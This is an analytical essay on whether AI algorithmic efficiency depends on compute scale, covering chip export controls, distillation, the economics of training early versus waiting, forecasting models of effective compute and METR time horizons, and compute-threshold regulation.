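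Its estimates are also very imprecise for the labs that matter most here. The estimate for OpenAI corresponds to a tenfold advantage over small developers, but one standard error either way gives a range from 1.4x to almost 80x. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. After adjusting for release dates, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developers. A company that could reliably reuse everything it had learned would presumably be more consistent, although some of those models were specialised for tasks that MMLU-Pro doesn't test.

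### Chips don't spread

A follower can copy a method or an answer, but it has to get its own processors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have got around this partly by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against such arrangements. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using remote access to bypass the existing controls.

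The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that they know will give companies headquartered in China more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked data centres count as one towards this limit. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

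The limit is low by frontier standards, but it would still allow some large training runs. At 40% of capacity, 760 H100s could perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2 in about four months. A company that did this would have no H100s left for experiments or customers, and K2 is already well behind the frontier.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that could learn all it needed from papers and rivals' models wouldn't expect such a long delay. But the estimate comes from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in how harmful the rule appears.

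Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the chip controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American labs trying to stop distillation while the government restricts chips. If Chinese labs now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from each measure. The current lags don't fully reflect either one, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule took effect.

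### Getting capability by downloading it

A lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute is still a very large developer. Universities, small firms and individuals can't train anything close to a frontier model. According to Fudan University, companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. Most people outside the large labs get capable models by downloading them.

Know-how reaches smaller developers very quickly. Moonshot needed months of work to get within 64 days of the frontier, but anyone with enough hardware could run the resulting model on the day it came out. People with an ordinary gaming computer wait longer, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task can fall enormously, as Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects points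 out, while the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Anyone who downloads the model gets that ability without needing to know how the model works or how to train one. This is why AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare.

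Developers who download models depend on a few companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to publish its next generation. Baidu became more open, releasing a model after DeepSeek's success. If all these companies stopped publishing, Moonshot and DeepSeek could still train better models, but universities and small firms would be left with the last ones they had downloaded. Fully open projects such as OLMo offer some protection because they publish the data and code that others need to learn how to train a model, but someone would still have to pay for the chips.

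## Is the learning worth the cost of going first?

A lab could learn a lot from an early training run, keep most of that knowledge from rivals, and still lose money because waiting would have saved more than the knowledge was worth. Economists have studied this trade-off in factories since the 1960s.

### Experience as an investment

Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962; reprint 1971), treated learning as a by-product of investment. Growth in capital per worker couldn't fully explain the rise in income per person, and Arrow proposed experience as part of the explanation. In his model, a firm buys new machines to make a profit. Each machine also gives people new problems to solve, and what they learn makes later machines more productive. Other firms get much of that benefit without paying for it, so firms invest less than would be best for the economy as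 a whole.

One of his examples was an ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years. Its output per hour of work still rose by nearly 2% a year, or about a third in total. The staff seem to have learned a good deal without new equipment, so Horndal fits poorly with a theory that ties learning to investment. A lab's engineers might likewise keep finding savings with the chips they already have.

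Robert Solow's *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* later combined Arrow's idea with a separate process of innovation. Practice brings continuous improvement, which lowers costs fairly smoothly, while innovations arrive in discrete steps. In AI, reducing the time a cluster loses after failures is continuous improvement, and the Transformer was an innovation. A $1 billion training run probably contributes more to continuous improvement than to innovation.

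In Arrow's model, firms learn without planning to. In 1981 Michael Spence asked what a firm should do if it knows that producing more now will lower its costs later. 李's *学習効果と動態的市場競争* summarises the answer for a monopolist that values future profits as much as present ones and knows its future demand and costs. Such a firm should always produce until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of making a unit at the end of its planning period, rather than the current cost.

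Suppose a product's first unit costs $100 and the unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm plans to make one unit this year and seven next year. An extra unit this year would cost $80, but the firm would then make units three to nine next year instead of two to eight, which saves $31. The extra unit's net cost is therefore $49, the same as the cost of the ninth unit. If the firm can sell it for $60, it records a loss of $20 on that unit this year but is $11 better off by the end of next year.

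This works only if the firm keeps the $31. If its rivals learn just as much from the extra unit, and competition lowers next year's price as fast as costs fall, customers get the $31 and the firm is left with a $20 loss. Memory-chip makers learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from their own, so they had some reason to sell early chips at a loss, but less than Spence's monopolist had. An AI lab also knows much less than that monopolist about future demand and costs.

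### When waiting finishes the job sooner

Scientists who run large simulations face a simpler version of the problem, because computers improve whether or not any particular scientist uses one. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer, and the scientists wait s months before buying a new one, the total time in months is:

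T = s + N · 2^(−s/18)

A job that takes 41.2 months on today's computers would take 26 months on a computer bought a year from now. Scientists who waited that year would finish after 38 months, about three months sooner than if they had started immediately. Waiting helps only when the job would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26 months, on today's computers.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, waiting to start a training run can make it finish sooner only if the run would otherwise take more than 12/ln 3, or about 11, months. If a frontier lab waits a year to start a four-month run, the run will take only 1.3 months on the same chips. This can save the lab money, but the run will finish more than nine months later than if it had started immediately.

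A follower with a tenth as many chips would need 40 months for the same run if it started now. It would finish soonest by waiting about 14 months before starting, for a total of 25 months including the wait. So followers can have a good reason to wait even if they care only about speed, while a lab with plenty of chips doesn't.

These results assume that efficiency keeps improving at the expected rate. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same calculation, warns that Moore's law "is not a law but an extrapolation" and will eventually fail. It adds that records for the largest simulation are short-lived and usually have little scientific impact, though they may help to advertise a new computer.

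Renting chips can also become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI processor rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much compute. If rental prices rose that much while efficiency tripled, a $1 billion run would cost $433 million a year later, rather than $333 million.

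### Breaking even on a $1 billion run

How much a lab saves by waiting depends on how much of the efficiency gain it would get without its own practice. Suppose efficiency triples in a year and half of the gain, on a log scale, depends on that practice. Tripling is the same as two successive gains of about 1.73x, and a lab that waits gets only one of them. Its $1 billion run would cost $577 million next year, a saving of $423 million.

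If some know-how leaks from rivals, waiting saves more:

Saving = C · (1 − g^(−(1 − p·(1 − s))))

Here C is the cost of the run today, g is the yearly efficiency gain, p is the share of that gain that depends on practice, and s is the part of that share that reaches the lab from rivals. The table shows what a lab would save by postponing a $1 billion run for a year.

| What the efficiency gain depends on | Saving if efficiency triples | Saving if it rises tenfold |
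|---|---|---|
| None of it depends on the lab's practice | $667 million | $900 million |
| Half depends on practice, and a third of that half arrives from rivals | $519 million | $785 million |
| Half depends on practice, and none of that half arrives from rivals | $423 million | $684 million |
| All of it depends on the lab's practice | $0 | $0 |

The shares are illustrative. The half is roughly what experience contributed in wartime factories, and the third is roughly the spillover between memory-chip makers. Nobody has measured either share for AI.

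A lab that trains early gives up the saving from waiting and has to earn it back through learning, revenue or a stronger position against rivals. If half of the threefold gain depends on practice and none of what the lab learns leaks to rivals, it will get 1.73 times as much from each later training dollar as a lab that waits. It recovers the $423 million saving once it has spent $577 million on later training, because the lab that waited would need $1 billion to do the same work.

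If a third of the know-how leaks, the early lab's advantage is only 1.44x, and it gives up $519 million by not waiting. It has to spend about $1.17 billion on later training to break even. The leak doubles this break-even spending because it makes waiting more attractive and shrinks the early lab's lead.

Frontier labs may well spend that much. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, although this also pays for serving customers. If a lab plans to spend $10 billion on training next year, an early run pays for itself by making that training 7% more efficient, even if waiting would have saved the full $667 million. A lab that plans to spend $500 million would need its training to become 2.3 times as efficient. Learning can therefore justify going first when a lab is about to train on a much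 larger scale, but it rarely does otherwise.

However, this calculation attributes everything the lab learns that year to the early run. A lab that waits could spend the $667 million it saves on experiments, so the early run is worth its extra cost only if the lab learns more from it than it would from those experiments.

### What a follower can skip

Exploration may account for more of the cost of going first than the final training run does. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending. At that share, a $1 billion run comes with about $9.4 billion of other research compute. A follower that skipped a tenth of that, because the leader had already found out what works, would save $940 million, which is more than a lab would save on the run by waiting for efficiency to triple.

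Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, which weakens it as evidence that followers skip exploration. Without those models, the share was 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The true share without Hailuo is probably higher, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research that went into Hailuo from the total. Even so, the difference between the two companies could be much smaller than it first appears.

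The shares also can't show how much exploration a company skipped. A follower could avoid most of a leader's failed experiments and still spend the same proportion of its own budget on exploration. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs, Z.ai about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million, so the two Chinese companies' exploration budgets were roughly 1/24 and 1/41 of OpenAI's. The shares were still fairly similar because the Chinese companies also spent much less on their final runs.

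Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by frontier developers would provide better data. Anthropic published its listing documents in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. But the figure doesn't separate training from serving customers, or final training runs from experiments.

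Strauss and O'Reilly add in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply its computing power and sell its models. The best evidence on how a frontier lab divides its research compute is therefore still an estimate for OpenAI in 2024, when reasoning models had barely appeared.

### One large run or many smaller ones?

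Suppose a lab wants to know how well a new method will perform in a $1 billion run. It could do that run, or for the same money it could do 99 runs that cost $10 million each and 100 that cost $100,000 each, then fit a line to the results and extend it to $1 billion. If every run has the same amount of random error and performance follows a straight line on a log scale, the prediction will have less than a quarter of the error of the single large run. The lab could also use the small runs to compare several methods instead of testing only one.

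But small runs can't reveal a change in the trend that begins above $10 million, however many a lab does. Repeating them also won't correct a mistake they all share, such as the warm-up that was too long for Kaplan's smallest models. A larger run can expose both problems without costing $1 billion, since a $100 million run would already show whether the trend continues for another factor of ten.

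GPT-4.5 illustrates what a very large run can and can't teach. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final runs in 2024, including GPT-4.5, so that run cost somewhat less. Hundreds of small runs couldn't have taught OpenAI's engineers to spread training over several clusters or to find rare faults, though large rehearsals taught them some of this.

Training GPT-4.5 tested only one design, so it was much less useful for finding better training methods than spending the same money on comparing several designs would have been. OpenAI may have learned something more valuable about where to spend its compute, because it later built GPT-5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, but we don't know how much GPT-4.5's results influenced that decision. Once GPT-4.5 was on sale, rivals could also see how it compared with smaller reasoning models, so OpenAI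 couldn't keep that lesson to itself.

Engineering know-how is easier to keep from rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic uses to assign work to different kinds of chips across its cloud suppliers. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build and lowers costs. A rival can't copy it by sending questions to Claude. But like most engineering of this kind, it doesn't reduce the number of operations a model needs.

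### What else the money buys

Labs train large models mainly to sell and use them, not to learn from training them. According to Forlini, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. The difference is about $66 million a day, so the $667 million saved by waiting equals about ten days of revenue after compute costs.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of going first, because a lab that waited would still have its older models to sell. If rivals match the new model after three months, the model has to bring in $667 million more in that time, after compute costs, than the older models would have. For Anthropic, that would be an increase of about 11% in quarterly revenue after compute costs. This seems achievable for a company whose revenue had grown about 2.5-fold since the previous quarter, but a $10 billion run would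 need to more than double Anthropic's quarterly revenue after compute costs.

Anthropic's compute spending fell relative to its revenue because customers bought far more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its compute costs rose about sixfold over that period, while its revenue rose about 31-fold. The heavy early spending resembles Spence's advice to lose money early, but the falling ratio isn't evidence that practice made training cheaper.

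Contracts for chips are another reason to train now. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Parekh puts the total at about $800 billion, perhaps because he also counts deals with SpaceX and data centre leases. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes this money even though its customers can leave at any time.

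A lab that has already agreed to pay for chips saves by waiting only if it can put them to another use or rent them out. That may be worth a lot when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reports that xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

A lab uses its chips this year because it has already contracted for them. One good reason to sign those contracts is that the lab may not be able to get enough chips later. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers are also its competitors and could put their own needs first. Cheaper training methods won't help a lab much next year if it can't get the chips to use them.

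A lab with rivals also loses more by waiting. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as getting AI to improve its own development, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic was trying to persuade investors to pay for its plans, though, so it had a reason to make heavy spending sound necessary. If a better model speeds up research on the next one, a lab that waits a year loses more than that year's sales, because its researchers also spend the year working with a weaker model. They could use a rival's model instead, but only if the rival sells its best one.

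An earlier release also brings in more data from users, which can show the developer where the model fails and what people want it to do. This is learning by doing in the ordinary sense, but it comes from serving customers rather than from training. A cheaper model could provide much of the same information if enough people used it. We have no good estimate of the data's value, so it is hard to give it much weight.

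A company with Anthropic's sales could justify an early $1 billion training run on revenue alone, so the fact that labs keep training early is very weak evidence that they learn much from it.

### If every lab waited

A lab that waits may be relying on its rivals to practise. Suppose half of the threefold gain depends on practice, but all of the resulting know-how leaks to other labs. A lab that waits while another trains pays $333 million for its run next year, saving $667 million. If every lab waits, nobody practises, so the same run costs each of them $577 million, a saving of only $423 million.

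This is the problem Arrow identified. Suppose ten labs want the same capability next year, and one of them does a $1 billion run now. It gives up the $423 million it would have saved if they had all waited. But the other nine then pay $333 million each instead of $577 million, saving $2.2 billion together. Even if only a third of the know-how leaks, they save about $870 million, roughly twice what the first lab gave up. So the learning could be well worth the cost to the industry even when it isn't to the lab that pays.

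However, the industry needs only one of the ten labs to do this. If several labs train at once, they will pay to learn many of the same lessons. If Arrow is right, firms will invest too little in experience because others share the benefits, but rivalry pushes frontier labs to invest more, since each fears that another will get ahead. We don't know how strong either effect is, so we can't tell whether labs do too much early training or too little. The calculation also covers only the cost of training, not any good or harm from having more capable models sooner.

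Labs could avoid some of the duplication by sharing what they learn from large runs. But a lab that expected to share everything would have less reason to pay for the first run, unless the others helped to fund it.

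## What should forecasters change?

Forecasters usually treat compute and efficiency as two separate trends and multiply them to get effective compute. This does no harm while both trends continue. But the resulting forecasts could be badly wrong if labs spend less or a government limits what they can do, because large amounts of compute may have helped keep efficiency rising.

Many forecasts depend on effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute that AI will need to automate coding. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI will affect the economy, also uses effective compute. Its developers acknowledge that this measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses differences between small and large runs.

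### Two forecasts from the same past

Suppose training compute has grown 4.1x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute has grown 12.3x a year. Growth in training compute then drops to 2x a year. If efficiency improves with time regardless of what labs do, it will still grow 3x a year, and effective compute will grow 6x.

If efficiency follows compute instead, its growth rate falls in the same proportion. On a log scale, compute growth of 2x a year is 49% of 4.1x (ln 2 / ln 4.1), so efficiency now improves by 3^0.49, or about 1.7x a year. Effective compute then grows only about 3.4x a year.

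| What efficiency follows after the slowdown | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to repeat the last three years' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3x | 12.3x | 3 years |
| Time | 3x | 6x | 4.2 years |
| Half time, half compute | 2.3x | 4.5x | 5.0 years |
| Compute | 1.7x | 3.4x | 6.1 years |

A forecaster who assumes that efficiency depends on time rather than compute would therefore expect a delay of 1.2 years, when the true delay could be 3.1 years. The same assumption could also lead the forecaster to underestimate progress if compute growth speeds up. With compute growing 8x a year, effective compute would grow 24x a year if efficiency depended on time and about 40x if it depended on compute.

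The last row of the table describes the long run. If efficiency depends on accumulated experience, it responds gradually to a slowdown, because labs keep gaining experience even when they stop increasing their spending. A factory that makes 100 cars every year has made 100 after one year, 200 after two and 300 after three, so its experience keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

For example, suppose a lab holds its yearly compute constant after a long period of 4.1x annual growth. Its cumulative compute still rises 76% in the first year, 43% in the second and 30% in the third. If efficiency had been tripling each year because of growth in cumulative compute, it would now improve 1.55x, then 1.32x, then 1.23x, for a total of about 2.5x over three years. A forecaster who expected efficiency to keep tripling every year would predict 27x. One who assumed no further improvement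 once yearly compute stopped growing would also be wrong, though by much less.

A fixed dollar budget does somewhat better than this because chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before, efficiency gains would eventually settle at about 1.26x a year instead of falling to zero.

### A model in which efficiency follows compute

The most developed forecast of this kind is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It predicts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. The model has two equations:

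Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F turns effective compute into a time horizon, and k is a constant. λ measures how much more progress labs make when they run more experiments, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises.

If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also argue that F is a power law, so that doubling effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. Writing g for a continuous growth rate, this gives:

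g(Y) = γ · [g(C) + (λ/β) · g(E)]

They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. If both kinds of compute grow 4.1x a year, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles every 6.7 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If both grow only 2x a year, the time horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

The research equation can be rearranged as an experience curve, in which A^β is proportional to the running total of E^λ. If λ is 1, this is Wright's law with cumulative experiment compute in place of cumulative output. In the model, experience comes from experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab could stop enlarging its final runs, keep expanding its experiments, and find new methods just as fast. The time horizon would then double about every 14 months, with all of that growth coming from better methods. The model therefore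 supports the view that efficiency depends on compute, but not that labs must practise at full scale.

Treating experiment compute as the only input to research is a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that it rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. They also tried adding human researchers as a second input, but still left out research done by AI. In that version, halving compute growth lowered the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6x a year.

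The dates are based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply that compute will grow at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slow. On this forecast, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

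The delays could be even longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. The researchers found some sign of this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, and allowing for it lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. Otherwise, the two families fitted the power law well over about four orders of magnitude. But this test can't check the forecast's assumption about what makes methods improve, which matters most for learning by doing, because every model in a family uses the same methods.

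### Faster than the model allows

METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about 10x a year, compared with 3.3x at the old rate. OpenAI's compute had previously grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, so if the two were still proportional, compute would now need to be growing about 10x a year. Spending on compute has been growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Even allowing for cheaper chips, this means compute has been growing only 4x to 5.4x a year.

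Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, and one candidate is AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had warned that their model would stop working if AI research began to accelerate in this way.

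But AI's contribution to research can't explain the whole change, because the faster trend began in 2024, before coding agents were much help. Reasoning models are a more likely cause of the early part. Some of the apparent change may also come from how METR measures time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because a new version of METR's test showed a faster trend.

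The new rate makes the published dates obsolete even if compute slows down. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If a month of work is 167 hours, reaching a one-month time horizon would take about 2.6 more doublings. That would happen around September 2027 at the current rate, or around June 2028 if the growth rate halved tomorrow. A slowdown matters less for milestones this close. For distant milestones, the original argument still applies, and forecasters should ask how much of the recent speed-up would remain if labs had to ration chips.

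### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and then improves its own software very quickly, without waiting for new chips. This requires better algorithms to keep raising capability while compute barely grows, so methods that help only in larger runs are a serious obstacle.

The extreme case is the formula K = min(A, T) · T from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which better algorithms (A) raise capability (K) only until A equals training compute (T). If T is 100 and automated researchers raise A from 10 to 100, capability rises tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect, so automated research would bring a burst of progress followed by a halt.

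The unused algorithms become useful when compute grows. If the lab doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. A forecaster who estimates efficiency the usual way, by dividing capability by compute, would conclude that algorithms had become twice as good that year, although nobody had discovered anything. Much of the past growth in measured efficiency could be of this kind, and such growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

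Nobody knows how close AI is to this extreme. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed might avoid the limit by looking for methods that improve small runs.

The paper also estimates how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research needs to be. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
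- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the number of points gained for a given proportional increase in efficiency

The paper puts the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, and the last number at about 6.5. One more point of capability would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper's estimate of the actual rise, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers, is about 9%. According to the paper, even that is probably too high, but the figure should increase as models improve.

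These numbers come from a period when training compute was growing quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. The return to research would then be 0.5, and each point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 31%. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, although it is otherwise sceptical that a shortage of data would do so.

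Forethought's earlier analysis of scale-dependent algorithms explains where such a halving could come from. The estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400x with compute growing as it did, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed therefore lengthens the time for efficiency to double from about 7 months to 13. Even the 155x gain comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

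Forethought points out that scale dependence could also raise a forecast. Each increase in compute may make a new group of algorithms worth finding. If so, we have little reason to think that the algorithms available at 10^32 FLOP will be only as good as those labs found at 10^27 or below. An automated research effort that began with much more compute might find very large gains that nobody can detect today.

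The timing of automation matters as well as the rate. If AI takes over research just after a big increase in compute, it may have many unexplored methods to work through. If it takes over after years of flat compute, human researchers may already have found most of those methods. Forecasters who accept that past gains depended on scale should lower their central estimate of progress on fixed compute. They should also widen the range, because estimates based on the past would be less reliable and could be too high or too low.

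### What a six-week delay costs

A small test of these ideas came at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI developers need to slow down, but not stop, to avoid serious risks. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

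The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The two views are compatible. Amodei was describing Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, which can change a lot in six weeks, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive.

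The estimate depends most on the assumption that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can then keep looking for better methods, and whatever they find will improve the postponed run and make up for part of the lost time. If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research would make the run about 13% more efficient when it starts. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the run would be about 30% more efficient.

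The AI Futures Project's estimate also assumes that researchers don't need the results of the postponed run to keep making progress, so it is not independent evidence that researchers learn little from large runs. Under the strong form of the learning-by-doing argument, they do need those results. A six-week postponement would delay everything by six weeks if all further progress depended on lessons from the run, and would add a delay of about four days if only a tenth of progress did.

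The same group's estimates for other measures show what its model treats as important:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postpone one pre-training run by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | about 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |
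| Cap compute for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027 | about a year to the intelligence explosion |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Their plan takes chips away from both experiments and final training runs for as long as the cap lasts. A 14-day wait also has more effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress.

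Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The agreement between these estimates isn't very reassuring, because they all rely on closely related models.

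Anthropic's delay could provide some evidence. If the company's measured efficiency gains slowed noticeably between November and January while its researchers had as many chips as before, that would suggest the researchers had needed the large run. But six weeks is short, and the same researchers may have been working on security and alignment instead.

### When a tenth of the compute is enough

Forecasts of how quickly capabilities spread raise the same question about efficiency. Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget equal to a tenth of what a frontier model took to train. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until that budget is enough is:

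N = ln 10 / ln g

N is 2.1 years at 3x a year and 5.1 years at 1.57x, the rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs. The choice between these rates changes the forecast by three years.

Followers have caught up in about three to ten months, depending on the test, partly because their budgets grow. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and both budgets grow 4.1x a year, the follower's effective compute grows 12.3x a year. The follower then matches the leader's old model after 11 months.

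The follower can also learn from the leader's work in ways that an average rate of progress doesn't capture. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have cut their compute needs four- to sevenfold by means other than waiting. A reduction of that size shrinks a tenfold gap to between 1.4x and 2.5x, which takes two to four months to close. This fits the observed lags quite well, but the fit is partly circular because the estimated reduction comes from two followers that caught up quickly. Measured lags also leave out any time the leader had the model before releasing it.

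Forecasters shouldn't assume that today's lag will stay the same if the frontier slows down. When effective compute grows 12.3x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute. If compute growth falls to 2x a year for everyone, closing the same gap takes about six months if efficiency gains depend on time, and about eight if they depend on compute. The follower would be no further behind in capability, but it would take longer to reach the leader's current level. If only the leaders slow down, the lag will shrink.

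Forecasters should predict the gap in effective compute, then convert it into months. They should also forecast when people can download a capable model separately from when a given developer can train one, because efficiency mainly determines the second date.

### More access and a higher frontier

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the largest, do more with the compute it has. The developers that spend most can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as their older capabilities spread to others.

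Suppose a frontier lab can use 10^26 FLOP and a smaller company 10^25. If efficiency triples for both, the company can now do what used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the lab can do what used to take 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Scale-dependent methods make the performance effect stronger than the access effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale. At those rates, even if neither bought more chips, the gap in effective compute between a frontier lab and a very small developer would widen by two thirds every year.

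Safety forecasts need to account for both effects. When the first dangerous model appears depends on the largest developers, but when hundreds of groups can train one depends on efficiency at much smaller scales. Using the same threefold rate for both could lead forecasters to predict the second date too early.

### Rules based on training compute

Governments can use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because it is fairly easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as efficiency improves.

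Suppose a law requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because models above that level have a worrying ability. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years developers can produce models with the same ability using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law won't cover those models. To keep covering them, the law would have to lower its threshold threefold a year. Over the same two years, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold at their recent rate, so a law meant to cover only the most capable models would have to raise its threshold.

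A rule about a particular danger needs a compute threshold that falls as efficiency improves, while a rule about the frontier needs one that rises with the largest training runs, so a single threshold can't serve both. Neither kind works well against distillation, which takes very little compute.

Some proposals would ban large training runs rather than regulate them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement to restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. As Forethought notes, the proposal limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and part of its argument for restricting research is that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the limit in 4.2 years.

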